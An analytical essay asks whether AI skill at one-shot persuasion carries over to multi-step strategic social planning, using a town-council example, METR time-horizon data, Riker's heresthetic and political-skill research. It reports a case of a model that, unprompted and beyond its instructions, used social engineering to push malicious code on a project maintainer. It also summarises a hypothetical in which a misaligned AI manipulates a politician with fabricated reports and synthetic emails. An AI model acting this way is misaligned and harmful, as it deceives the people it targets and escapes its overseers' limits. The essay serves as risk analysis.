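# One-shot persuasion and strategic social planning: does AI skill at the first carry over to the second?

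## Persuading one person and steering a group: what is being compared

Social influence means getting other people to believe or do something. Research on AI systems has concentrated on one form of it, one-shot persuasion, which means changing one person's belief or choice in a single message or conversation. Much of politics and business relies on another form, strategic social planning, which means bringing about a chosen outcome that depends on several people, through a series of steps adapted to how they respond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Researchers know far less about whether the same models can do strategic social planning, or whether the persuasion result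 is evidence that they can.

Suppose a resident wants a nine-member town council to turn a disused bus depot into a park. Convincing one councillor that the park is a good idea is one-shot persuasion. It might take fifteen minutes, and by the end the resident has a fair idea of whether it worked. Getting the council to fund the park within a year is strategic social planning. Three councillors like the idea, three oppose it and three are undecided. The same budget also has to pay for the library roof, and the chair of the finance committee decides which proposals reach a vote.

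A forecaster needs to know how the two abilities relate because most of the available scores measure persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, counts a significant shift of opinion in dialogue as successful persuasion. In its attitude-reversal experiment, GPT-5.2 succeeded 82.6% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro 98.8%, and the report treats high success rates as a substantial risk of society-wide manipulation. If persuasion and planning are one ability, high scores like these are evidence of risk from both. If they are separate, a persuasion score, high or low, is weak evidence about planning, because a system that argues no better than the average councillor could still work out whose vote to seek, and when.

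People use the word "persuasion" loosely, which obscures the difference between persuading one person and steering a group. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Whether that forecast has come true depends on what counts as persuasion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article by Linch (2026) for the research group Forethought, includes one-on-one dialogue, mass persuasion, relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies. Under that broad definition, Linch places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, while accepting that they beat professionals in experiments. The two judgements are compatible because they are about different tasks.

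### Where the line runs

One-shot persuasion takes place in a single conversation, which can include several messages. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation could run from two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the target (the person being persuaded) and the persuader's reply. The conversations about policy had a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The persuader could therefore hear an objection and answer it, which is a kind of adaptation. These conversations still count as one-shot because the persuader and target were strangers who met once, and because the target rated the policy again as soon as the conversation ended. The persuader had no chance to return the next day or talk to the target's friends.

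Some cases are close to the border between one-shot persuasion and strategic social planning. A chatbot that talks separately to a million voters is doing one-shot persuasion a million times, and it could swing an election without planning for how those voters affect one another. This is the best argument for inferring a risk to society from a persuasion score. A companion app that works on one user for six months takes many steps but has only one target, so it falls between the two definitions.

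Lists of dangerous AI capabilities already roughly separate the two abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists "persuasion and manipulation" separately from "political strategy". The latter covers the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and use influence among multiple actors in a rich social context, which is close to strategic social planning. Long-horizon planning, in any domain, is a third entry. The paper's example of evidence for political strategy is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs and negotiations. This is a weak test, because someone may correctly predict that the council will reject the park without knowing how to change the result.

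Official documents draw the distinction less finely. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI models, lists capabilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" separately from "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", but has no entry for planning that works through other people. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording fits an AI system that chats with the councillor better than one that never speaks to her and gets the park funded by advising the resident on whom to see first.

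### Five differences between the tasks

The most obvious difference is the number of people, which means the persuader has to choose whom to talk to. The park needs five of nine votes, so the resident must win two of the three undecided councillors and can leave the opponents alone. In a one-shot experiment, the researchers make that choice. Pushing harder also does not always work on a group. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports on group discussions in which models made accusations, defended themselves and sometimes played adversaries who had to avoid detection. A stronger inclination to persuade did not consistently go with better group outcomes, and models inclined to go along with others could shape the result by taking in information and keeping a low profile. Inclination to persuade is different from skill at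 it, so the finding leaves open how a highly skilled persuader would have fared.

The steps of a plan can also depend on each other, so that each is possible only if the last one worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the park needs a cost estimate, a place on the finance committee's agenda, the committee's approval and a majority in the full council. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 95% per step, it has an 81% chance. Being slightly more persuasive at every step therefore makes a large difference to the whole plan, but this would be true even if planning were only repeated persuasion. A stronger reason to think planning is more than that is that a planner also chooses the steps. If the resident finds a regional grant that needs only two steps, the chance at the same 80% per step is 64%. To match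 that on the four-step route through better persuasion alone, the resident would have to raise the chance at every step to about 89%.

Hidden information matters in both tasks, but a persuader can often succeed without knowing it. Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, knowledge and wants to others in order to explain or predict what they do. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box without her seeing, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a child could pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. They similarly argue that a model may succeed at open-ended persuasion with memorised arguments, standard rhetoric or a supply of new facts, whatever the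 target thinks. The resident can also try children's health, flood drainage and house prices in turn until something appeals to the councillor. This approach will not help with a councillor who publicly objects to the cost but has privately promised the depot to a developer.

Councillors also talk to each other and have their own goals. If the resident tells one of them that the park will be a quiet garden and another that it will have a skate ramp, the two may discover the discrepancy before the meeting. An undecided councillor who learns that her vote is the fifth can hold out for a new crossing in her ward. Opponents who hear of the campaign can start their own. In a typical persuasion experiment, the target has nobody to consult and nothing to gain by pretending to be unconvinced, so the persuader's best message does not depend on what anyone else will do.

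The last difference is the delay before feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations, each with an outcome recorded as soon as it ended, and a developer could in principle train a model on such data. The council passes only one budget a year. If the park proposal fails, the resident cannot easily tell whether the mistake was the cost estimate in October or a careless remark in February, and cannot try the other version on a second council. The delay also gives early gains time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants months later, most of the change in attitude had gone. That loss matters much more if the councillor votes in spring than in a test scored on the day.

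An experimenter can vary these features one at a time, for instance by showing or hiding what the target wants while the rest of the task stays the same. Without that sort of control, a model's failure at a group task is hard to read, because any of the five could be responsible. Together they mean that getting the park funded calls for several things that the chat with one councillor does not:

- knowing who decides, who can block the decision, and who tends to follow whom
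- elicitation, which is finding out what another party knows or wants by asking or probing before acting on it
- an order of approach, since the finance chair may only listen once two colleagues are on board
- something to trade, and promises that survive being repeated to other councillors
- agenda control, meaning changing the outcome by choosing the options, their order or who takes part, without changing anyone's preferences (putting the park and the library roof into one package, say)
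- noticing that a plan has failed, and dropping it.

An eloquent resident who had none of these could persuade every undecided councillor in the autumn and then learn in March that the park had never been on the agenda.

### What "carries over" could mean

Someone who asks whether skill at persuasion carries over to planning may be asking whether those who are good at one tend to be good at the other, whether one skill includes the other, or whether practising one improves the other. The answers can differ. For example, fit people tend to be good at both running and swimming, but neither skill includes the other, and a summer of running does little to improve anyone's swimming.

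Persuasion and planning skill are correlated if the same models tend to score well on both, and for many forecasts that correlation would be enough. If the models that convince the most councillors also get the most parks funded, a forecaster can use the cheaper persuasion test in place of the planning test, whatever the reason for the match. The reason could simply be model size. In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) tested models on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and found that scores generally rose with model size but varied across the dimensions of social intelligence that they measured. Even closely related outcomes can be uncorrelated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the expert comparison, reports that AI conversations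 raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. An opinion and a signature are much more closely related than a chat and a budget vote, so the correlation between persuasion and planning needs to be measured before anyone relies on it.

Funding the park involves some talking, so planning appears to include persuasion, while a single persuasive chat need not include any planning. If so, a model that steers councils well is probably a decent persuader, but a good persuader may or may not be able to steer a council. Even the first inference can fail because, as Shevlane and colleagues note, a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. A model that plans well but persuades poorly could have someone else do the talking. The abilities may also overlap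 without either containing the other. Zamani and colleagues divide social intelligence into inferring what others think and choosing actions based on those inferences, and the chat and the campaign could both draw on the same skill at inference but require very different choices.

The most practically important question is whether training a model to persuade one person also makes it better at steering a group, because a company that trained a model to sell insurance might unintentionally make it better at building coalitions. Researchers use "transfer" for any case where skill at, or training on, one task makes a system better at another. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of transfer in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. They collected 432 group conversations in which AI facilitators, each set up for a specific task, helped people discuss, negotiate or reach consensus. From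 these conversations, a model learned a general way of facilitating that worked about as well across the different settings as instructions written by hand for each one. However, this was transfer between group tasks, and the model's job was to help the group, which is a smaller step than going from one-to-one persuasion to getting one's own way in a group.

Evidence against a shared ability is usually a dissociation, in which a system does well on one task and badly on another thought to need the same ability. The idea comes from neuropsychology, where an injury may destroy one function and spare another. Neuropsychologists are somewhat cautious about a single dissociation, because the task the patient fails may simply be harder. They put more trust in a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Similarly, if an AI model persuades individual councillors but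 loses the budget vote, this may only show that budget votes are difficult. A model that won the vote while persuading individuals poorly would be much better evidence that the abilities are distinct.

There are three views of how persuasion and planning are related. The first is that both draw on a single general ability, so a model that gets better at persuading a councillor will eventually get better at getting parks funded. The second is that they are separate abilities, so progress in conversation is little evidence that a system can find out what nine people want and act on it in the right order. The third is that access and chance matter more than either skill. On this view, the resident's main difficulty is getting the finance chair to take a meeting. As Tadepalli puts it in the essay's subtitle, AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

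## The view that both are one general ability

Few people explicitly say that persuasion and planning are one general ability. Supporters of the view tend to start from the broader claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will be good at getting people to do things. Linch calls persuasion in the broad sense "a loose family of abilities", which is a weaker claim but still groups persuasion with planning. Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence fits the view less well. If planning depends on general intelligence, his forecast implies that AI will be better at persuasion than at planning for a while.

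### Shared components

Persuasion and planning both need fluent language, knowledge of the world and some idea of what other people think. Training a better model usually improves all three at once, and scores on many different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that became much better at understanding one councillor would probably also become better at understanding a council of nine.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests how greater intelligence could make an AI more persuasive. A financial market maker stands ready to buy and sell shares, and earns the difference between the two prices. Buyers and sellers accept this because they no longer have to wait for each other. Binder thinks most persuasion is similar, in that the persuader finds an action that benefits both sides and presents true evidence that it does. A more intelligent system should find more of these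 actions. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects that bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models.

Binder writes about persuasion, but the argument extends easily to groups. Suppose the undecided councillor wants a new crossing in her ward, and the resident notices that a grant for parks also covers safe routes to parks. The resident now has an honest argument for that councillor and is one vote closer to a majority. Finding a package that five councillors will accept is a larger version of finding a deal that one will accept, so a system that searches well should be good at both.

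But the search depends on knowing what each councillor wants, and a councillor who has privately promised the depot to a developer will not volunteer that. Also, two skills that share components improve together only if the component that is improving matters to both. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the models' advantage over experts to how quickly the models supplied large amounts of information, and coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. That speed is useful in a 14-minute chat but would be less useful to a resident who has three weeks to prepare for a meeting with the finance chair.

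### Plans made of conversations

Most of the steps in the park campaign are conversations, so a system that is better at conversations should be better at the campaign. Small gains per conversation also matter more in longer plans, because they compound. A plan that needs all ten of its independent steps to succeed will work 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

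The plan has an even chance of success when each step succeeds about 93% of the time. A forecaster who looked only at whether whole plans succeeded would therefore see mostly failures for a long time, then mostly successes once the success rate per conversation rose by a few percentage points. Supporters of the view can use this to answer anyone who points to AI systems that talk well and plan badly. If planning is repeated conversation, a system that is good but not yet extremely reliable at each step should do poorly on long plans.

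The system may not need to become more persuasive if it can try each step twice. If the tries are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the step succeeds 99% of the time.

In at least one real case, a model used persuasion as a step in a longer task. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond what its instructions allowed while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, though nobody had told it to persuade anyone. But the model had only one person to win over, and the rest of its plan was technical, so the case is very different from a council vote.

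The compounding calculation also depends heavily on the steps being independent of each other, and the tries too. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to a ten-step plan when the tries affect each other or fail for the same reason.

| Assumption | Success per step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 90% | 35% |
| Two independent tries per step | 99% | 90% |
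| Two tries, but half of first failures have a cause that no further try can fix | 94.7% | 58% |
| Two tries, but one failed first try in five provokes opposition that ends the plan | 97.2% | 75% |

The councillor with the secret promise will turn down a second pitch for the same reason as the first, so trying again will not help. If half of first failures are like this, even unlimited tries would not raise the plan's chance of success above 60%. Failed attempts also give other people information. An opponent who hears that the resident has approached the same councillor twice can start a campaign for the library roof, which would make every later step harder.

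Another problem is that compounding works against the persuader when targets compare notes. Suppose the resident gives each councillor an account of the park that contradicts the others. Nine councillors make 36 pairs. If each pair independently has a 2% chance of discovering a contradiction, the resident has only a 48% chance of going undetected. With five councillors there are ten pairs, and the chance is 82%.

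Dependence between steps can also help. If two colleagues follow the finance chair on every vote, winning over the chair makes the next two steps nearly certain, and multiplying the probabilities would underestimate the chance of success. But the resident gains only by knowing who follows whom and going to the chair first. The calculation takes the list of steps and their order as given. A resident who is 99% reliable at each of ten steps will still fail if the list leaves out the finance committee.

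### General planning and METR's time horizons

Supporters of the view would answer that AI systems are also getting better at choosing the steps. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on many of its tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes in much less than two hours.

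METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these findings in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

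The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

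METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The park campaign is a long task of this kind, whereas a chatbot's separate conversations with a million voters are a short task repeated a million times. METR's original paper also attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and being better at adapting to mistakes, both of which the resident needs.

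However, the tasks are largely software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so extending the result to dealings with people is an inference. The best support for it is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth across domains but very different horizon lengths. Suppose social planning follows the same pattern, with a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's. Reaching software's current horizon would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the current software rate and just under four at the older one. This is perhaps the most serious reason to expect planning to catch up, but it assumes that the horizon for social planning grows at roughly the software rate.

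There is reason to doubt that general progress in AI extends equally to strategic social planning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for success). Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and steering a yearly budget vote is such a task.

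METR's own update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal notes that METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so the speed of improvement is hard to predict.

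Performance also drops between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Neither tested whether a model could steer a group, so performance could drop further in a council campaign.

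Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in a council, which matters for the compounding argument. An agent that breaks a program can usually restore the earlier version and try again, and the program will behave as it did before, so getting better at correcting mistakes helps the agent a lot. Councillors remember a failed attempt and may respond differently to the next one. Some of what METR measures as progress in planning may therefore be progress in recovering from errors, which is harder to do with people.

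### How much persuasion is enough

Another argument is that a system only slightly better than people at persuasion could have large effects, whether or not persuasion and planning are one ability. If so, a forecaster should worry about persuasion scores even if they don't predict planning.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this kind of case by imagining an AI that wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI tells her so. Over the following month, she also hears from her chief of staff that the adviser is rarely at work, reads a think-tank report with graphs that an AI fabricated, and receives a flood of emails, some synthetic, demanding action on an issue the adviser told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest it can find. According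 to the essay, an AI could probably get most people to do something "slightly crazy" this way, but it probably could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3 and is unlikely to need to.

The essay addresses the problem of targets comparing notes. The politician's colleagues use the same AI, so they repeat its story when she checks it with them. The AI may also avoid outright lies by highlighting some evidence and omitting the rest, which leaves no contradiction to discover. This is a fair answer for a government that already relies on one AI system, but it is much less convincing for the town council, where two members can compare notes in the pub.

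The essay treats the request as modest, but the AI making it is highly capable. The scenario is set when AIs outperform people at every remote work task, and a month of coordinated hints through staff, reports and emails is already strategic social planning. The scenario plausibly describes what a system with both abilities could do, but it gives no reason to think that a system skilled at one-shot persuasion will also be skilled at strategic social planning.

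The argument seems stronger if the AI does less of the planning. A likeable system with a small advantage in persuasion could approach many people and keep working with the few who respond. If each approach has a 1% chance of winning over a capable helper, 300 independent approaches have a 95% chance of winning over at least one, who can then do the planning. In the park campaign, a retired council clerk who has grown fond of the chatbot would help more than any improvement in its arguments. But the hundreds of people who said no may talk to each other, and a clerk who knows the council well enough to run the campaign will probably have her own ideas for the depot.

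## The view that they are separate abilities

The case for separate abilities begins with the fact that a resident can win a council vote without changing any councillor's mind. The political scientist William Riker invented the word "heresthetic" for this kind of skill. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) describes it as "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly" and contrasts it with rhetoric, which converts people by persuasive argument. In a later essay, which Tulis quotes in *Riker's Rhetoric of Ratification*, Riker calls both of them techniques of winning, but says that with heresthetic, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all".

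Forms of heresthetic include agenda control, inventing a new option, and voting against one's real preference to get a better final result. Reframing is another form, but it is harder to tell apart from persuasion. Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes how policymakers can rescue an unpopular policy by reframing it to appeal to attitudes people already hold. The resident might present the park as flood protection, for example. If a councillor then rated the park more highly, any persuasion experiment would count that as persuasion. The distinction is much clearer when the planner changes only the options, their order or who takes part.

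### How the Convention of 1787 changed course

Riker's main example is how the delegates who wrote the US Constitution settled on a method for choosing the president. Early in the summer of 1787 they voted 8–2, with one vote per state, for election by the national legislature. In September they voted 9–2 for what became the electoral college. Riker credits the change mostly to Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature.

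On 17 July, Morris proposed election by the people and lost 9–1. The plan then gave the president a single seven-year term, and the delegates were due to vote on the length of the term before the ban on a second term. A delegate from Georgia moved to postpone the vote on length, Morris seconded the motion, and the Convention then removed the ban 6–4. Riker thinks the delegates would almost certainly have kept the ban if they had approved a long term first.

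A president could now seek re-election from the legislature, which many delegates feared would lead to "intrigue". James McClurg of Virginia then proposed that the president serve for life, subject to good behaviour. The motion failed 6–4, but it made election by the legislature look like a choice between a president who bargained for re-election and one who served for life. According to James Madison's notes, only three or four delegates really wanted life tenure. Riker works out that at least six others must have voted for it against their own preferences.

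Two days later, Morris's side allied with the small states to replace the legislature with electors. The Convention reversed this within a week, partly because distant states complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital. In September, a committee proposed the version that lasted. Electors would meet in their own states, which avoided the cost of the journey. Small states got more electors than their populations justified, and state legislatures could allow a popular vote. Riker thinks the committee designed the package to satisfy everyone who might oppose election by the legislature.

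The story is good evidence that rearranging a decision can succeed where argument has failed, but weaker evidence that the two require different abilities. Riker suspects that Morris planned the whole sequence of motions on 17 July, but admits that nobody can verify it. Argument also contributed to the outcome. Roger Sherman of Connecticut began the summer believing that an executive independent of the legislature was the essence of tyranny, but ended it defending the electoral college because it would make the president independent. Riker calls this "a remarkable instance of persuasion". Morris also spoke more often than any other delegate, so the Convention's best planner may also have been one of its best persuaders.

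### Winning by choosing the order

A small example separates the two more cleanly. Suppose the town council can afford only one of three things: the park, the library roof or a tax cut. The nine councillors fall into three equal groups, which rank the options as follows:

- park supporters: park, then roof, then tax cut
- library supporters: roof, then tax cut, then park
- tax-cutters: tax cut, then park, then roof.

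In a vote between two options, the park beats the roof 6–3, the roof beats the tax cut 6–3, and the tax cut beats the park 6–3. Whatever the council chooses, six of its nine members would have preferred something else.

The chair of the finance committee decides to hold two votes. The first is between the roof and the tax cut, and the second is between the winner and the park. If everyone votes sincerely, the roof wins the first vote and then loses to the park. But the library supporters may look ahead and see that the roof would lose to the park, their last choice, while the tax cut would beat it. If they vote for the tax cut in the first vote, it wins and then beats the park. The other two groups vote the same way whether or not they look ahead, so the result depends only on whether the library supporters do.

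The chair could also hold back one of the other options for the second vote.

| Option held back | Winner if councillors vote sincerely | Winner if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | Tax cut |
| Library roof | Library roof | Park |
| Tax cut | Tax cut | Library roof |

A chair who wants the park should hold back the park if her colleagues vote sincerely and the roof if they look ahead. Assuming she shares the park supporters' ranking, wrongly holding back the park is the worse mistake. It gets her the tax cut, her last choice, while wrongly holding back the roof gets her the roof, her second choice.

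Suppose she values the park at 1, the roof at ½ and the tax cut at 0, and let *p* be the chance that her colleagues look ahead. Holding back the park is worth 1 − *p* on average, and holding back the roof is worth *p* + ½(1 − *p*). She should therefore hold back the park only if *p* is below one third.

Nobody's preferences change in the table. The chair needs to know how her colleagues rank the options and how they will vote. Their votes are hard to learn by asking, because a councillor who plans to vote against her own favourite has a reason to hide it. Persuasion would give the chair another way to win. If she persuaded two of the tax-cutters to put the park first, it would beat the tax cut 5–4 and still beat the roof 6–3. The park would then win in any voting order, whether or not anyone looked ahead.

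The main limit on the example is that the order of votes matters only when no option can beat all the others, though a chair can sometimes keep a popular option off the agenda. Riker argues that this condition is common, because when people judge the options by several standards, it is almost certain that no option can beat every other. The Convention came close to a real case. In July, election by the legislature beat the use of electors. In August, having the two houses vote jointly beat having them vote separately, and then a motion for electors ended in a tie. This is a weaker case than the council's circle, because one vote was a tie and a month passed between the July and August votes. The delegates treated it as a deadlock and later sent the question to the committee that produced the electoral college.

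### Political skill at work

Whether the same people tend to be good at both is a separate question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from research on office politics. Ferris, Treadway and colleagues (2007), in *Political Skill in Organizations*, define political skill as the ability to understand others at work and to use that understanding to influence them. They divide it into four dimensions, which they presume to be correlated but distinct:

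- social astuteness, or reading people and situations accurately
- interpersonal influence, or adapting one's manner to get the response one wants
- networking ability, or building useful contacts and alliances
- apparent sincerity, or seeming honest and free of hidden motives.

Interpersonal influence and apparent sincerity would help the resident most in a conversation with one councillor. Networking ability is closer to the skill required to run the campaign, and social astuteness would be useful in both. If persuasion and planning were entirely separate abilities in people, interpersonal influence and networking ability should be almost uncorrelated.

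Interpersonal influence and networking ability are clearly correlated. Bentley, Treadway and colleagues (2017), in *The Moderating Effect of Employee Political Skill*, surveyed 86 employees of an American food-service franchise and 217 employees of a parcel company in Mexico. The correlation was 0.58 in the American sample and 0.61 in the Mexican one. Across all pairs of political skill dimensions, correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 in the American sample and from 0.59 to 0.76 in the Mexican one. With a correlation of 0.6, someone who is above average on one dimension has about a 70% chance of being above average on the other.

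Short questionnaires are also imprecise, which tends to make the measured relationship weaker than the true one. Adjusting for the reliability of the two scales raises the correlations between interpersonal influence and networking ability to about 0.70 and 0.80. Ferris, Blickle and colleagues (2008), in *Political skill construct and criterion-related validation*, tested the structure of political skill using ratings from 467 employees and from others who assessed them. The data supported both four separate factors and a single broader factor behind them. These results suggest that the two abilities are related.

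The outcomes that each dimension predicts are better evidence that the abilities are separate. *Career success implications of political skill* reports a survey of 191 employees in a wide range of occupations. Political skill was associated with four of the five career outcomes, and networking ability dominated these associations. Being convincing in person seems to have mattered less than knowing the right people. The pattern was different for job performance. Munyon, Summers and colleagues (2015), in *Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, combined the results of many studies and found that networking ability, interpersonal influence and apparent sincerity all predicted job performance, but social astuteness did not. This counts against the view that understanding other people matters most for political success.

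Political skill also appears to be different from general intelligence. *Development and Validation of the Political Skill Inventory* (Ferris, Treadway and colleagues, 2005) found no correlation between the two, and Munyon and colleagues found that political skill predicted job performance even after they accounted for intelligence and personality. This counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will automatically be good at getting people to do things. But the comparison is between intelligence test scores and people's ratings of their own political skill, and intelligent people don't necessarily rate their own political skill highly.

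### How far self-report weakens the evidence

The usual questionnaire, the Political Skill Inventory, asks people how strongly they agree with 18 statements about themselves, such as "I am able to communicate easily and effectively with others". People who think well of themselves will tend to agree with most of them, which pushes up the correlations between the dimensions. Self-flattery could therefore explain part of the overlap, although imprecise measurement could also hide part of it. Some answers may also be wrong because people who are bad at reading others don't always realize it.

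*Method of assessing political skill for personnel selection* (Weng and Zhao, 2024) describes a situational judgment test, which asks people how they would respond to described situations. They found that the wish to look good affected scores on this test less than scores on the self-report scale. That is an improvement, but someone can know the best response to a difficult colleague and still handle them badly.

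Self-rated skill does not always predict results either. In Bentley and colleagues' two samples, its correlations with supervisors' later ratings of job performance were −0.04 and 0.01. They suggest that the jobs were so standardised that employees had little room for politics, which is plausible for preparing food or delivering parcels. In jobs where political skill does predict performance ratings, it is often unclear what the ratings measure. In *Dispositional antecedents and outcomes of political skill in organizations*, Liu, Ferris and colleagues (2007) found in two studies that reputation fully mediated the link between political skill and performance ratings. A rating is one supervisor's opinion, so an employee may earn a good one by persuading that supervisor without influencing anyone else.

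Research on negotiation avoids some of these problems because it can measure what people achieve. Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues (2008), in *Are some negotiators better than others?*, had participants bargain with several partners. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in objective performance and 19% of the variation in how people felt about the outcome. Some people are therefore consistently better negotiators across different partners. However, few of the personality traits measured reliably predicted who would do well, which is another reason to be cautious about questionnaires.

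These negotiations involved two people at a time, so they show that skill carries over from one partner to another, but not that it carries over to a group. To test that, researchers would need to have the same people persuade strangers individually and then build a coalition, and compare the results. Without such a study, the closest substitute is the correlations from the Political Skill Inventory, which suggest a moderate to strong relationship between self-rated abilities.

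### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists strategizing and social manipulation separately among six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. Strategizing covers the planning, forecasting and prioritizing that an AI would need to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them.

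Bostrom divides the abilities mainly because no one could tell from a single intelligence score what an AI could do. If researchers somehow established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, they would still not know whether it could talk its way out of confinement or outmanoeuvre a government. He therefore groups abilities by what they would allow an AI to accomplish. He also warns against imagining AI as a clever but socially awkward person, because that assumes its strengths and weaknesses will go together as they do in a familiar type of human.

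Both are good reasons to measure the abilities separately, but they are not evidence that the abilities will develop separately. Bostrom thought that a full superintelligence would excel at all six superpowers, and that an AI with one of them might use it to acquire the others. For example, a system that was good only at strategy could arrange for human programmers to make it more intelligent. His boundary between strategy and social manipulation also differs from the one between strategic social planning and one-shot persuasion, because his social manipulation includes persuading states and organisations to adopt a course of action.

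### Different tasks with shared causes

Supporters of a single general ability can accept that rhetoric and heresthetic are different tasks and still argue that mostly the same traits make someone good at them. The correlations between the dimensions of political skill fit this view, as does the case of Morris, who seems to have excelled at both rhetoric and heresthetic.

But people may be good at both because they practise both. An adult who persuades well has usually had decades in families, schools and workplaces to learn who follows whom and which promises cause trouble later. A language model can get a great deal of practice at conversation without ever living with the consequences of a failed coalition, though it has read about coalitions, which surely helps. A correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 among people is therefore a poor guide to the correlation among AI models, which could be higher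 or lower. Moore and colleagues' experiment, which varies whether the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, is more direct evidence about AI.

Even a large overlap may not be enough if the missing part is essential. The finance chair could be an excellent speaker, know every councillor's ranking and run meetings perfectly, so a test that averaged her abilities would give her a very high score. But if she holds back the park and misjudges how far ahead the library supporters think, she still ends up with the tax cut.

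This view is most plausible as a claim about AI systems at a particular time. If the shared causes improve from one model to the next, and the missing part improves with them, planning will lag behind persuasion for a while and then catch up. The view makes a distinctive long-term prediction only if some parts of planning need experience or information that general progress does not supply. The two abilities can be built separately. Meta's Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, used one component to choose its moves and another to write its messages. But Cicero is weaker evidence about a general-purpose model that learned both from the same data.

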